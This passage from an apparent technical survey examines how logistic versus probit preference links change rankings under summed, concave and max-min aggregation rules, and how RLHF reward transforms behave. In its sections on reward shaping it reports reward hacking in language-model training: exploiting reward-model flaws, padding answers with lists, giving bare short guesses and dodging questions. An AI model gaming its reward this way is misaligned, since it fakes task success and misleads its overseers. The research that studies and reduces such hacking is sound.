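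Most preference data pool choices from different people, and the pooled data can appear to follow a different link from any individual's. Suppose everyone follows the logistic link exactly, but for both a over b and b over c, half the population has a 99% preference and the other half has an 81% preference. In both populations below, the pooled preference is 90% for each pair.

| Population | a over b, by half | b over c, by half | Pooled chance that c beats a |
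|---|---|---|---|
| The same people have both strong preferences | 99%, 81% | 99%, 81% | 2.6% |
| Each half has one strong preference | 99%, 81% | 81%, 99% | 0.24% |

A single logistic judge with two 90% preferences would produce an upset in the third pair 1.2% of the time. The first population produces upsets about twice as often, while the second produces them less than half as often as even the probit link predicts. No single link can describe both populations, because they have the same two pooled preferences but different results for the third pair.

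Careless answers have a similar effect. If 1.6% of answers are coin flips and the rest follow the probit link, two pooled preferences of 90% again give an upset rate of 1.2%, the same as for a logistic judge. A few people who misread the question would be enough to change the result of the additivity test.

Testing one person at a time avoids this problem, but a single judge then has to compare a and c about 1,500 times without earlier choices influencing later ones. That is feasible for lifted weights or faint tones, but not for essays or chatbot answers, because the judge would soon remember the previous choice and repeat it.

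## When adding, concave transforms and max-min reverse a ranking

Ordinary preference data seldom show which link is right, so analysts usually pick one by convention. That choice can determine which outcome a group ranks first, as four small cases show. The cases use known preference probabilities, so neither sampling error nor model fitting can affect the results. They also assume that everyone's noise has the same size, so that a score of 1 means the same for everybody. This assumption is strong but common. Dong and colleagues, for example, set the noise scale to 1 for every annotator.

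### Adding scores

This example reuses the three people whose complementary log-log total changed sign with the coding order. Person 1 prefers A to B with probability 0.99, and the other two each prefer B with probability 0.90. *The Sign Estimator* treats users' average utility as the reward that a language model should pursue. An analyst who shares that aim would add the three scores, with a positive total favouring A.

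| Link | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 4.595 | −2.197 | −2.197 | +0.201: A wins |
| Probit | 2.326 | −1.282 | −1.282 | −0.237: B wins |

Adding logit scores multiplies odds, so Person 1's odds of 99 to 1 for A exceed the combined odds of 9 × 9 = 81 to 1 for B. A 99% preference is worth 2.09 times as much as a 90% preference on the logit scale but only 1.82 times as much on the probit scale, where two 90% preferences outweigh it.

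Rescaling cannot reconcile the two totals, because multiplying the probit scores by any positive constant leaves their total negative. A factor of 1.702, for example, changes it from −0.237 to −0.403. A common factor is also harmless when the total is the training target. For rewards that are linear in an answer's features, *The Sign Estimator* shows that two reward functions that differ only by a positive factor lead to the same set of trained models, provided the developer tries every strength of the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point.

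The two links produce different winners when Person 1's preference for A lies between 98.8% and 99.5%. Below that range B wins under both links, and above it A does. The range is 0.7 percentage points wide, and after 1,000 comparisons an observed rate of 99% has a standard error of 0.3 points. An analyst with real data might therefore be unable to tell whether the choice of link changes the winner.

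Pooling everyone's choices into one data set is another rule. If each person contributes the same number of comparisons, A wins 39.7% of them, so B ranks ahead under every symmetric link. Pooling averages probabilities, so it makes almost no difference whether Person 1 prefers A 99% or 99.99% of the time.

The same arithmetic applies when the scores are for different properties of an answer instead of different people. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) compares two answers with a reference answer on two properties, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. One answer beats the reference 90% of the time on both properties. The other beats it 99% of the time on one property but only 45% on the other. Their summed logit scores tie exactly, at 4.394, although the first answer is clearly better for anyone who wants both properties.

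Wang and colleagues attribute the tie to adding raw Bradley–Terry scores and propose a log-sigmoid transform. But the tie also depends on the logistic link. With a probit link, the summed scores are 2.563 for the balanced answer and 2.201 for the lopsided one, so the balanced answer ranks higher, as they want, without any transform.

### Adding transformed scores

Prioritarianism is the ethical view that gains matter more when they go to the badly off. In *Prioritarianism and Climate Change*, Adler and Treich (2015) express it by applying a concave transform g to each person's well-being and summing the results. Applying this rule to preference scores also assumes that the scores measure well-being.

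Two people have each compared outcomes X and Y with the same baseline. One prefers X to the baseline with probability 0.99, and the other with probability 0.70. Each prefers Y to the baseline with probability 0.90. The square root is a simple choice of g.

| Rule | Logit scores: X, Y | Probit scores: X, Y |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 5.442, 4.394: X first | 2.851, 2.563: X first |
| Sum of square roots | 3.064, 2.965: X first | 2.249, 2.264: Y first |
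| Sum of logarithms | 1.359, 1.574: Y first | 0.199, 0.496: Y first |
| Lowest score | 0.847, 2.197: Y first | 0.524, 1.282: Y first |

X has the larger plain sum under both links, by 24% in logit scores but only 11% in probit scores. Its lead comes from a single very high score, which the square root reduces more than the others. After the square root is applied, X keeps its lead only with logit scores. Rescaling the probit scores can't restore the lead, because multiplying every score by k multiplies both sums of square roots by √k.

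Sums of square roots have no obvious meaning, but an analyst can convert them to probabilities using the *equally distributed equivalent*, the score that would be as good as the actual outcome if both people had it. For X, this score corresponds to a preference probability of 91.3% under the logistic link and 89.7% under the probit link. Y gives both people 90%, so X is slightly better than Y under the logistic link and slightly worse under the probit link.

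The square root belongs to a family named after the economist Anthony Atkinson. Fleurbaey and Zambrano (2024), in *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion*, write it as

g(s) = s^(1−η)/(1 − η), or ln s when η = 1.

The parameter η measures aversion to inequality. η = 0 gives the plain sum, η = ½ gives the square root (apart from a constant factor), and very large values approach the max-min rule. As η increases, the top-ranked option changes from X to Y at η = 0.70 with logit scores and at η = 0.45 with probit scores, so the two links give opposite rankings for any η in between.

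Fleurbaey and Zambrano report that η = 0.5 and η = 1 are frequent choices in applied work on inequality. Here the links give different rankings at 0.5 but the same ranking at 1. Two surveys they cite put people's average aversion to income inequality at about 3, where Y ranks higher under both links. But those surveys were about money, and it isn't clear that the same η would suit scores based on how consistently people choose.

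### What happens when only the unit changes

A ranking can also change when the link stays the same and only the unit of the scores changes. This happens with another well-known family of concave transforms, named after Serge-Christophe Kolm and Robert Pollak:

g(s) = −e^(−αs), with α > 0.

Maximizing the sum of g(s) is the same as minimizing the sum of e^(−αs). *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) combines annotators' rewards with a rule of this kind. The rule gives the average reward at one setting of its coefficient and approaches the lowest reward at the extreme.

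With α = 0.5, the totals for X and Y are as follows. Smaller totals are better.

| Scores used | X | Y | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit scores | 0.755 | 0.667 | Y |
| Logit scores divided by 1.814 | 1.073 | 1.091 | X |
| Probit scores | 1.082 | 1.054 | Y |

Dividing the scores and the logistic noise by 1.814 gives the noise a standard deviation of 1 and leaves every preference probability unchanged. The rescaling still reverses the ranking, because α = 0.5 represents a weaker aversion to inequality when the scores are smaller.

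To see how much weaker, suppose two people start with equal scores. Fleurbaey and Zambrano show that under the Kolm–Pollak rule, a gain to one, however large, can justify a loss to the other of at most ln 2/α, or 1.39 points when α = 0.5. On the logit scale, a person who starts at 90% could then fall to 69%. On the probit scale, the same person could fall to 46%, and would end up preferring the baseline.

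In logit scores, the second person loses 1.35 points if X is chosen over Y, which is close to the limit beyond which no gain could make up for the loss. The first person would have to gain 6.6 points but gains only 2.4, so Y ranks higher. Dividing the scores by 1.814 reduces the loss to 0.74 points, which a gain of 1.20 would offset. The first person now gains 1.32, so X ranks higher.

Y comes first again with probit scores (third row of the table). Moving from logit to probit scores with the same α shrinks the unit, which weakens the aversion to inequality and helps X. The bend in the conversion curve also reduces the advantage of a 99% preference, which helps Y. These two effects happen to cancel here. With α = 0.33, logit scores put Y first and probit scores put X first, the opposite of what happened with square roots.

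Analysts who agree on the probit link can still disagree about the unit. With α = 0.3, X comes first if the unit is the standard deviation of the difference between two errors, but Y comes first in Thurstone's unit, which makes every score √2 times as large.

Nebel (2021), in *Utils and Shmutils*, argues that the α in the Kolm–Pollak family has a unit, like a growth rate per year, and so must be converted when the scores are rescaled. If the scores are divided by 1.814, an α of 0.5 per logit becomes 0.907 per new unit, and the ranking stays the same. Nebel is replying to some economists who reject the family because a rule that depends on whether we measure well-being in "utils" or "shmutils" looks absurd. Sakamoto (2021), in *Can Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings Show Compassion*, makes the same point with money. If a dollar is worth 100 yen, a concave function designed for dollars must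 be applied to yen amounts multiplied by 0.01.

This reply works for any change of unit but not for a change of link. Converting α from logits to probits would require a fixed ratio between them, but the ratio rises from 1.6 near an even split to almost 2 at a probability of 99%.

### What happens when the zero moves

With Atkinson transforms, by contrast, the ranking depends on where the zero is but not on the scale of the scores. Multiplying all scores by the same positive number only multiplies every total by a constant (or adds a constant, when η = 1). But suppose the analyst replaces the baseline with a slightly better option, which both people prefer to the old baseline 65% of the time. Under the logistic link, every score falls by 0.62. The sums of square roots become 2.47 for X and 2.51 for Y, so Y now ranks first even with logit scores.

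Subtracting 0.62 from every score doesn't change a Kolm–Pollak ranking, because it multiplies every term by the same factor. But a new baseline seldom shifts everyone's scores equally. It shifted the two pork judges' scores by different amounts, which is why two of the diets changed places under the concave rule.

Negative scores cause the Atkinson family more trouble. Anyone who usually prefers the baseline to an outcome gives that outcome a negative score, which has no real square root or logarithm. Placing the zero at the lowest score that any available option gives anyone avoids negative scores, but Nebel shows that adding an option nobody would ever choose can then change the ranking of the others. Suppose Ann and Bob are equally badly off, and we can either give them 1 unit each or give Bob 3. With the zero at their present level, the square-root rule ranks helping both higher, by 2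 to 1.73. Now add a third option that would make both of them 100 units worse off. The zero drops by 100, and giving Bob 3 units now ranks higher, by 20.15 to 20.10.

Nebel proves that no other concave transform can avoid both problems if scores can be positive or negative and multiplying them all by a common factor must not change the ranking. Sakamoto cites a related theorem that Deschamps and Gevers proved in 1978. It covers rules that treat everyone alike, respect unanimous preferences, ignore people whom a choice doesn't affect and meet a minimal equity condition. If the ranking must also stay the same when all scores are rescaled by a common factor or shifted by a common amount, the only such rules are the plain sum and *leximin*, a version of max-min that breaks ties by looking at the next-worst-off person.

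A preference model fixes neither the unit nor the zero of its scores, so an analyst who wants a concave transform has to justify at least one of them on other grounds. The logarithm is a partial exception because multiplying one person's scores by a constant adds the same amount to every outcome's total. The ranking therefore stays the same even if the size of the noise differs between people. The logarithm still needs positive scores and a meaningful zero.

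### When the worst-off person's score decides

The max-min rule is the least sensitive to the link, even though it depends on one extreme score, as long as every score comes from a direct comparison with a common baseline. If p_k(x) is the probability that person k prefers outcome x to the baseline, then the person's score for x is F⁻¹(p_k(x)).

1. The link F is increasing, so its inverse is increasing too. The person with the lowest probability therefore also has the lowest score.
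2. The lowest score for x is then F⁻¹ applied to the lowest probability for x.
3. Because F⁻¹ is increasing, X's lowest score is above Y's exactly when X's lowest probability is above Y's.

Step 3 compares only probabilities, so the ranking is the same under the logistic, the probit and every other symmetric link. The proof doesn't use symmetry, so it also covers the Gumbel-curve link. Changing the link also doesn't change the ranking under leximin or by the median person's score, because both use only the order of the scores.

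The proof requires everyone to have the same link and the same noise size. Suppose the second person's noise in the X and Y example is four times the first person's, so the second person's scores should be four times as large. X's lowest logit score is then 3.39 and Y's is 2.20, which puts X first instead of Y. The probit scores give the same reversal, so the unequal noise causes it, not the choice of link.

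The links no longer agree when scores are chained. Suppose that under X, the worst-off person prefers X to the baseline 99% of the time in direct comparisons. Under Y, the worst-off person has never compared Y with the baseline, but prefers Y to some intermediate option 90% of the time, and that option to the baseline 90% of the time.

| Link | X's lowest score | Y's lowest score | First |
|---|---|---|---|
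| Logistic | 4.595 | 2.197 + 2.197 = 4.394 | X |
| Probit | 2.326 | 1.282 + 1.282 = 2.563 | Y |

The numbers are the same as in the vote between A and B, with one 99% preference against two 90% preferences. A chain of two 90% steps implies 98.8% under one link and 99.5% under the other, and X's 99% lies between the two.

The choice of link is much less likely to change the ranking when the chain consists of mild preferences. Three steps of 60% imply a probability of 77.1% under the logistic link and 77.6% under the probit, so the links could disagree only if the competing direct preference fell between those two values.

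In practice, few fitted scores come from a single comparison. Maximum likelihood combines direct evidence about an outcome with indirect evidence from chains of comparisons through the other outcomes, and the two links weight that evidence differently. The proof therefore may not apply to max-min on fitted scores.

### How a change of link can pass for concern for the worse-off

In the square-root case, replacing logit scores with probit scores had the same effect as giving more weight to the worse-off person, because the function that converts logit scores to probit scores is itself concave above the baseline.

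To prove this, take the logarithm of the curve's slope, p(1 − p)/φ(z), and differentiate. The slope falls as the probit score z rises whenever

h(z) = φ(z)(2p − 1) − z·p(1 − p)

is positive. At z = 0, h is zero, and it returns to zero as z grows without limit. Its derivative simplifies to 2φ(z)² − p(1 − p), which starts at 0.068, falls below zero, and then climbs back towards zero without crossing it again. So h rises from zero and then sinks back towards it, staying positive all the way. The conversion curve is therefore concave for all positive scores and, by symmetry, convex for all negative ones.

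Statisticians use this property to compare the shapes of symmetric distributions. *Centre-free kurtosis orderings for asymmetric distributions* (Eberl and Klar, 2022) describes the standard definition, which Willem van Zwet introduced in 1964. A distribution G has more kurtosis than a distribution F if the function that maps F's quantiles to G's is convex above the median. By this definition, the logistic distribution has more kurtosis than the normal. The same effect on rankings occurs with any two links whose distributions van Zwet's definition can order.

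Suppose two analysts add scores without transforming them, one using logit scores and the other probit scores. They compare an uneven outcome, which two people prefer to the baseline with probabilities 0.99 and 0.50, and an even one, which both prefer to the baseline with probability 0.90. The logit analyst ranks the uneven outcome first, by 4.595 to 4.394, while the probit analyst ranks the even one first, by 2.563 to 2.326. If logit scores are the measure of well-being and all scores are positive, the probit analyst's rule is a prioritarian sum by Adler and Treich's definition.

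Changing from logit to probit scores has a larger effect when preferences are more extreme. Between 60% and 90%, the change shrinks the ratio of the higher score to the lower one as much as an Atkinson transform with η = 0.04. Between 90% and 99%, the equivalent η is 0.19, and between 99% and 99.99% it is 0.33. For extreme preferences it approaches 0.5, because the probit score then grows like the square root of the logit score. Adding probit scores for near-certain preferences is therefore nearly the same as adding square roots of logit scores.

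Switching from logit to probit scores resembles a prioritarian transform only above the baseline. Below it, the switch favours uneven outcomes. Suppose two people prefer one outcome to the baseline with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.50, and another with probabilities of 0.10 each. The logit totals are −4.595 and −4.394, so the second outcome ranks higher. The probit totals are −2.326 and −2.563, so the first ranks higher, even though one person almost always rejects it. A prioritarian transform must be concave over the whole range of well-being, so the probit link can't serve as one whenever some people prefer the baseline.

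Knowing the true noise distribution wouldn't settle which scores a prioritarian should treat as untransformed. If people's errors are Gumbel, then logit scores recover the underlying utilities, and any bend the probit link adds is a mistake. That would be a good reason to prefer logit scores as a description of how people choose, although the data can rarely show that the errors are Gumbel. But it wouldn't follow that a move from 99% to 99.9% does a person more good than a move from 50% to 80%, as the logit scale implies. A prioritarian has to answer that question about well-being separately, before choosing g.

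### How close the totals must be

The logistic and probit curves never differ by more than about one percentage point after rescaling, so these reversals matter little when preferences are moderate. A short calculation shows how small the effect is.

Let G be the sum of the absolute logit scores that favour A, and L the sum of those that favour B. The ratio of logit to probit score is 1.596 near an even split and rises steadily as a preference strengthens, because the conversion curve is concave. If every preference probability lies between 0.1 and 0.9, the ratio is at most 1.714. The probit total is then at least G/1.714 for A and at most L/1.596 for B. So if G is more than 1.714/1.596 = 1.074 times L, A wins under both links. The same argument works for a lead in probit scores.

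| Strongest preference in the group | Highest ratio of logit to probit score | Largest lead that a change of link could reverse |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.71 | 7% |
| 99% | 1.98 | 24% |
| 99.9% | 2.24 | 40% |
| 99.99% | 2.48 | 55% |

In the vote between A and B, A's logit total was 4.6% larger than B's, well inside the 24% limit. The bound also covers two outcomes scored against a common baseline if all the scores are positive, with X's total in place of G and Y's in place of L. For sums of square roots, the limits fall to 3.7% for preferences up to 90% and 11% for preferences up to 99%, because taking the square root of each score also takes the square root of the ratio.

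The largest reversals happen when one person has a near-certain preference and many others weakly prefer the opposite. Suppose one person prefers A 99% of the time, and everyone else prefers B 51% of the time. Under the logistic link, 115 others are needed to outweigh that one person, and under the probit link, 93. If the one person prefers A 90% of the time instead, the numbers are 55 and 52.

These limits show when a change of link could reverse a ranking, but they don't estimate how often it does. A lead of less than 7% can remain after a change of link, and usually will if strong and weak preferences are spread evenly over the two sides.

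Some evidence from language models suggests that even larger changes of rule may have little effect. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) used a reward model to predict each participant's rating of candidate statements, then picked statements by a utilitarian, an egalitarian or an intermediate rule. When people rated the chosen statements, only one comparison between two of the rules differed detectably from chance. These rules differ far more than a sum of logit scores differs from a sum of probit scores, so the link would probably have mattered even less there. The result might also reflect errors in the reward model's predictions, which would make any two rules harder to tell apart.

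As preferences approach certainty, the ratio of logit to probit score grows without limit, so a change of link could reverse a lead of any size. If the group includes someone whose fitted preference is 99.99%, one outcome's total may be 50% larger than its rival's on one scale and still be smaller on the other.

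## Transformed and worst-group scores in language-model training

As reinforcement learning from human feedback proceeds, the reward model scores a language model's new answers further and further above its old ones. This moves the scores towards the extremes of the scale, where the link functions differ most. The choice of link therefore matters even with a single judge, because the size of a score difference determines how strongly training favours one answer over another.

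### How a score difference becomes a training weight

A reward model is at best a proxy for what people want, as Lambert warns, so developers penalize the trained model π for moving far from its starting point π₀. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two. For each prompt, training maximizes

E[u(y)] − γ · KL(π‖π₀),

where u(y) is the training reward for answer y, the average is over answers drawn from π, and γ is the strength of the penalty. Collecting both terms under one logarithm turns this into a constant minus γ times the divergence between π and the distribution

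π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(u(y)/γ).

A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so π* is the optimum. Training that reaches π* multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(u/γ) and rescales the results to sum to one.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect with two answers that beat a reference answer 99% and 99.9% of the time. With raw logit scores and γ = 1, an answer's multiplier is proportional to its odds of beating the reference. These odds are 99 to 1 and 999 to 1, so training multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by about ten. If the reference is already good, people would hardly notice the difference between the two answers, and Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can measure it reliably.

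The two answers are 0.764 apart in probit scores, or 1.30 after multiplying by 1.702, which gives a factor of e^1.30, or 3.7. The scale factor only changes the effective strength of the penalty, but no choice of γ makes the two links agree, because the step from 99% to 99.9% is larger than the step from 50% to 80% in logit scores and smaller in probit scores. A weaker penalty increases the disagreement. With γ = 0.1, the logit factor of ten becomes about 11 billion and the probit factor of 3.7 becomes about 440,000.

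### Deriving the log-sigmoid transform

Any increasing transform of the reward keeps the answers to a prompt in the same order, so the order alone can't tell a developer which transform to use. Wang and colleagues start from an explicit aim, which is to sample the answers that the starting model would give, on condition that they are good. By Bayes' rule, that distribution is proportional to π₀(y) · p(good | y). Raising the second factor to the power 1/γ lets the developer adjust how strongly training favours good answers:

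π₀(y) · p(good | y)^(1/γ).

This matches π* when u(y) = ln p(good | y).

They call an answer good if a judge would prefer it to a chosen reference answer to the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model the probability of that is σ(r − r_ref), where r and r_ref are the two answers' scores and σ is the logistic link, also called the sigmoid. Hence

u = ln σ(r − r_ref).

The slope of the log-sigmoid is 1 − p, the chance of losing to the reference. A small increase in score raises the transformed score by almost the same amount for a very poor answer, by half that amount for one that ties with the reference, and by a hundredth of it for one that already wins 99% of the time. The log-sigmoid is therefore concave, and unlike the square root it accepts negative scores.

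Pairwise comparisons don't determine where zero lies on the score scale, so the reference sets it separately for each prompt. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores has no effect when training on raw scores, because it multiplies every answer's weight equally, but it does have an effect when the scores go through a curved transform. If one prompt's scores happened to be 5 points higher than another's, an uncentred log-sigmoid would treat nearly all of the higher-scoring prompt's answers as good already and barely distinguish between them.

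To combine several properties, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, Wang and colleagues add the transformed scores. Adding logarithms multiplies probabilities, so the sum is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good on every property, provided the judgements on different properties are independent for a given prompt and answer. That assumption could easily fail, for instance if some judges are lenient about everything, but it matters little for the two answers that tied in summed logit scores in the previous section. Whatever the dependence, the balanced answer, at 90% on both properties, is good on both between 80% and 90% of the time, compared with 44% to 45% for the lopsided answer, at 45% and 99%.

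The choice of references effectively weights the properties. Suppose the reference for the first property, where the lopsided answer scores 45%, is replaced by one 3 logit points lower. The balanced answer now beats the new reference 99.5% of the time and the lopsided one beats it 94.3% of the time. Multiplying by the second property's probabilities gives 0.895 for the balanced answer and 0.933 for the lopsided one, so the lopsided answer ranks first. An easy reference makes a property saturate early, and training then concentrates on the other property.

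### What the experiments found

Wang and colleagues tested the transform on Anthropic's comparisons of chatbot answers, about 44,000 for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. They trained a separate reward model for each property, using the 220-million-parameter T5-base, and then trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 against the rewards. For harmlessness, the reference was a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, because a refusal is a poor standard, they sampled 64 answers per prompt from the starting model and used an estimate of the 85th percentile of their scores as the reference.

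When training used one property at a time, the transformed reward gave higher win rates than the raw reward at every KL divergence from the starting model. This held for two judges that the training did not optimize against, a larger reward model and a prompted PaLM 2. Models trained on the transformed reward also produced fewer answers with very low or very high scores, and they relied less on raising the reward by formatting answers as lists or telling users to consult a professional.

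An ablation tested the two parts of the method separately. Centring the scores without transforming them made no difference, as expected from the formula for π*. Applying the log-sigmoid without centring did worse than using the raw reward.

For the combined task, the baseline was a weighted sum of raw rewards with the best of nine weights. The transformed sum outperformed it both in reinforcement learning and in best-of-k sampling with k up to 191. Best-of-k sampling draws k answers from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest combined reward. With only one reward, it would select the same answer under any increasing transform, so the best-of-k gain must come from how the two rewards are combined. However, an answer counted as a win only if it beat the starting model's median on both properties. This criterion is close to what the transformed sum maximizes, and a developer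 willing to accept less harmlessness for more helpfulness might prefer a different measure.

All these runs used the logistic link, so they are evidence for transforming logit scores and don't show how probit scores would have performed.

### The same answers under a probit link

Switching to probit scores flattens the top of the scale somewhat, but much less than the log-sigmoid does. The table gives each answer's multiplier for γ = 1, relative to an answer that ties with the reference.

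| Chance of beating the reference | Raw logit score | Probit score × 1.702 | ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.019 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 9 | 8.9 | 1.80 |
| 99% | 99 | 52 | 1.98 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 192 | 2.00 |

The probit column has no upper limit, but the ln p column cannot exceed 2 because no answer can beat the reference more than 100% of the time.

The balanced and lopsided answers have equal summed logit scores, so training on those sums leaves their relative probability unchanged. With the log-sigmoid transform, training multiplies the probability of the balanced answer relative to the lopsided one by 1.82. Summed probit scores, multiplied by 1.702, give a factor of 1.85, which is close to 1.82 only by coincidence. If the lopsided answer's stronger property rises from 99% to 99.9%, the probit sum favours that answer by a factor of 2.0, while the transform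 still favours the balanced one by 1.80. With a probit link and no transform, one near-certain preference can still make up for a mediocre result on another property.

### When the transform does not match the fitted link

The derivation also works with link functions other than the logistic. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes reward learning with a general link F, with Bradley–Terry as the case where F is the sigmoid. If a developer fits the reward model with F and transforms its scores with the same F, then F(r − r_ref) is the fitted probability p of beating the reference, and the training reward is ln p. For a probit reward model, the right transform is ln Φ(r − r_ref). Two developers who use different links but obtain the same fitted probabilities will therefore train towards the same model.

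Transforming scores with a link function that doesn't match the preference model gives the wrong probabilities. For example, a probit score of 2.33 means a 99% preference, but the sigmoid of 2.33 is only 0.91. Multiplying the score by 1.702 before applying the sigmoid corrects most of the error for answers near or above the reference, but not for very poor answers.

| True chance of beating the reference | Value used if probit scores × 1.702 go into the sigmoid | Value used if logit scores ÷ 1.702 go into Φ |
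|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98.1% | 99.7% |
| 10% | 10.1% | 9.8% |
| 1% | 1.9% | 0.35% |
| 0.01% | 0.18% | 0.000003% |

These errors barely affect ln p at the top of the scale. At the bottom, with γ = 1, the first error gives the worst answer 18 times the weight it should have, and the second gives it about 1/3,200 of that weight. The first error is more worrying in a harmlessness reward because it under-penalizes answers that people would almost always reject.

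Rescaling the scores can cause the same problem without any change of link. *CSPF* (2026), which combines several existing reward models, includes the log-sigmoid transform among its baselines and applies it to normalized scores. For example, if normalization divides Bradley–Terry scores by a standard deviation of 3, the score difference for a 99% preference shrinks to 1.53, which the sigmoid converts to 82%. The sum of the transformed scores may still be a useful reward, but it is no longer the logarithm of the probability that people would judge the answer good on every property.

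A transform matched to the link recovers only the fitted probability, and different links fit different probabilities when a reward model has to extrapolate. Taking the logarithm shrinks this disagreement for responses far above the reference, but not for those far below it. Suppose one response is preferred to a second 90% of the time, and the second is preferred to the reference 90% of the time. The logistic link implies that the first is preferred to the reference 98.8% of the time, and the probit link implies 99.5%, so with γ = 1 the weights differ by less than 1%. If both preferences are reversed, the links imply 1.2% and 0.5%, and the weights differ by a factor of more than two.

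### Later ways of reshaping rewards

A later paper, *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), keeps the idea of diminishing returns but drops the logarithm, using σ(r − r_ref) averaged over several reference answers. The reward is then a preference probability, bounded at both ends. In their main experiment, the researchers trained Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. An AI judge compared each trained model with the starting model, correcting for length. The model trained on the bounded reward won 70.8% of comparisons, and the one trained on the log-sigmoid won 47.6%. The one trained on the raw reward won 0.1% because it had learned to exploit flaws in the reward model.

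These results don't settle which shape is better. Fu and colleagues trained on a single reward, whereas the log-sigmoid's special advantage is in combining several. They also list one penalty strength for these runs, γ = 0.005, and the same γ restrains rewards of different shapes by different amounts. Wang and colleagues instead compared models at the same divergence, which required a smaller γ for the transformed reward.

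The two reward shapes differ most for bad answers. With γ = 1, raising an answer's chance of beating the reference from 1% to 10% multiplies its weight by 10 if the reward is ln p, but by only 1.09 if the reward is p. Bounding the reward stabilizes training, but the bounded reward hardly distinguishes poor answers from terrible ones.

Fu and colleagues also found that the reward model's implied preferences tracked the judge's win rates up to a probability of about 0.8 and became unreliable above that. If this is typical, the difference between 99% and 99.9% is mostly noise, whichever link function is used. Bounding the reward helped less under GRPO, an algorithm that has no critic and standardizes the rewards within each group of answers to a prompt. For one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, the raw reward did slightly better under GRPO.

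*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) takes its reward curve from the economics of consumption. Above a threshold τ the reward is ln(r − τ + 1), so gains diminish, and below it the reward is β(r − τ), so shortfalls are multiplied by β. The transformation was applied only to harmlessness, with τ = 0 and β = 2. Excluding ties, an AI judge preferred the new model's answers in 75% of comparisons for harmlessness and 52% for helpfulness. Removing the extra penalty below the threshold led the model to dodge questions, which severely reduced its helpfulness, while removing the curvature above the threshold changed little.

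Using a threshold of zero for every prompt has the weakness that led Wang and colleagues to centre their scores, but the uncentred transform still improved on the raw sum here. Maura-Rivero and colleagues chose the settings by searching on validation data, which may have found a threshold that suited this particular reward model. The formula also depends on the unit of the scores, since dividing them by 1.814 changes how quickly the curve flattens, so a probit reward model would need a new search for settings.

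*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) replaces an answer's reward with the share of the starting model's answers to the same prompt that the reward model scores lower, then transforms that share to suit the way the model will be used. Converting all the scores from logits to probits leaves these shares unchanged, but an answer that scores just above 99% of those answers counts the same as one that scores far above them. For models that will answer by best-of-N sampling, or face attackers who pick the worst of N answers, Balashankar and colleagues report win rates 3–8% higher than with other methods.

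Transforms of this kind need graded scores. Much current training uses rewards that are either 0 or 1, such as whether a program passes its tests. A transform g turns each reward into g(0) or g(1), so the transformed sum is a constant plus a multiple of the plain sum. GRPO's standardization removes both the added constant and the multiplier, so the transform has no effect. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with the plain sum of a correctness reward and a brevity reward, and the model learned to give a bare guess about nine tokens long. It solved 22% of problems within four attempts, compared with 63% when trained on the correctness reward alone. Training on the lower of the two rewards, a max-min rule over properties, also led to bare guesses and a 22% solve rate. Rewarding brevity only when the answer was correct kept the rate at 58%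 and still shortened answers by 44% relative to training on correctness alone.

### Training for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies the same max-min rule to groups of people. It fits a separate Bradley–Terry reward model for each group and chooses the language model that maximizes the lowest group's average reward, minus the usual KL penalty. Each step finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the language model to raise that average. If the groups are unlabelled, the method alternates between assigning each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their choices and refitting the reward models.

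Max-min training addresses the problem that a majority can outweigh a minority in pooled data. When one group of simulated users outnumbered another by ten to one, a single reward model predicted 72% of the majority's choices but only 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing. In one of three tests with Tulu2-7B, an open language model, a model trained with the max-min method won 57.8% of comparisons with the base model under the majority's preferences and 55.6% under the minority's. A model trained on ten-to-one pooled data won 56.0% and 45.0%. Each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points because there were only 50 test prompts, but the minority did worse under the ten-to-one pooling in all three tests.

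The choice of link can't affect max-min over single comparisons with a common baseline, but it can matter here because this method averages each group's rewards before taking the minimum. Suppose group 1 prefers the language model's answers to a reference with probability 0.99 on half the prompts and 0.50 on the rest, while group 2 prefers them with probability 0.90 on every prompt.

| | Average logit score | Average probit score |
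|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 2.298 | 1.163 |
| Group 2 | 2.197 | 1.282 |
| Worst-off | Group 2 | Group 1 |

The next update would favour group 2 under the logistic link and group 1 under the probit. The link can also change which finished model an analyst chooses. A second model whose answers beat the reference 89% of the time for everyone on every prompt would score 2.091 in logits or 1.227 in probits. The first model's lowest group average is 2.197 in logits but 1.163 in probits, so an analyst using logits would keep the first model and one using probits would prefer the second.

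A larger difficulty is that the zero point of each group's rewards is arbitrary. Chakraborty and colleagues write their objective in terms of each group's reward, without subtracting a reference answer's reward. Adding 1 to all of group 2's rewards would be equally valid, but it would make group 1 the worst-off under both links. Measuring each group's rewards from a common reference answer would remove the arbitrary constant, although the averages would still depend on the link.

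*MPO* (2025) shows that the max-min objective is closely related to a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, with weights that minimize the total. By the formula for π*, the trained model's probabilities then depend on the weighted sum of scores for every answer. The choice of link therefore affects the result even when the same group is worst off under both links.

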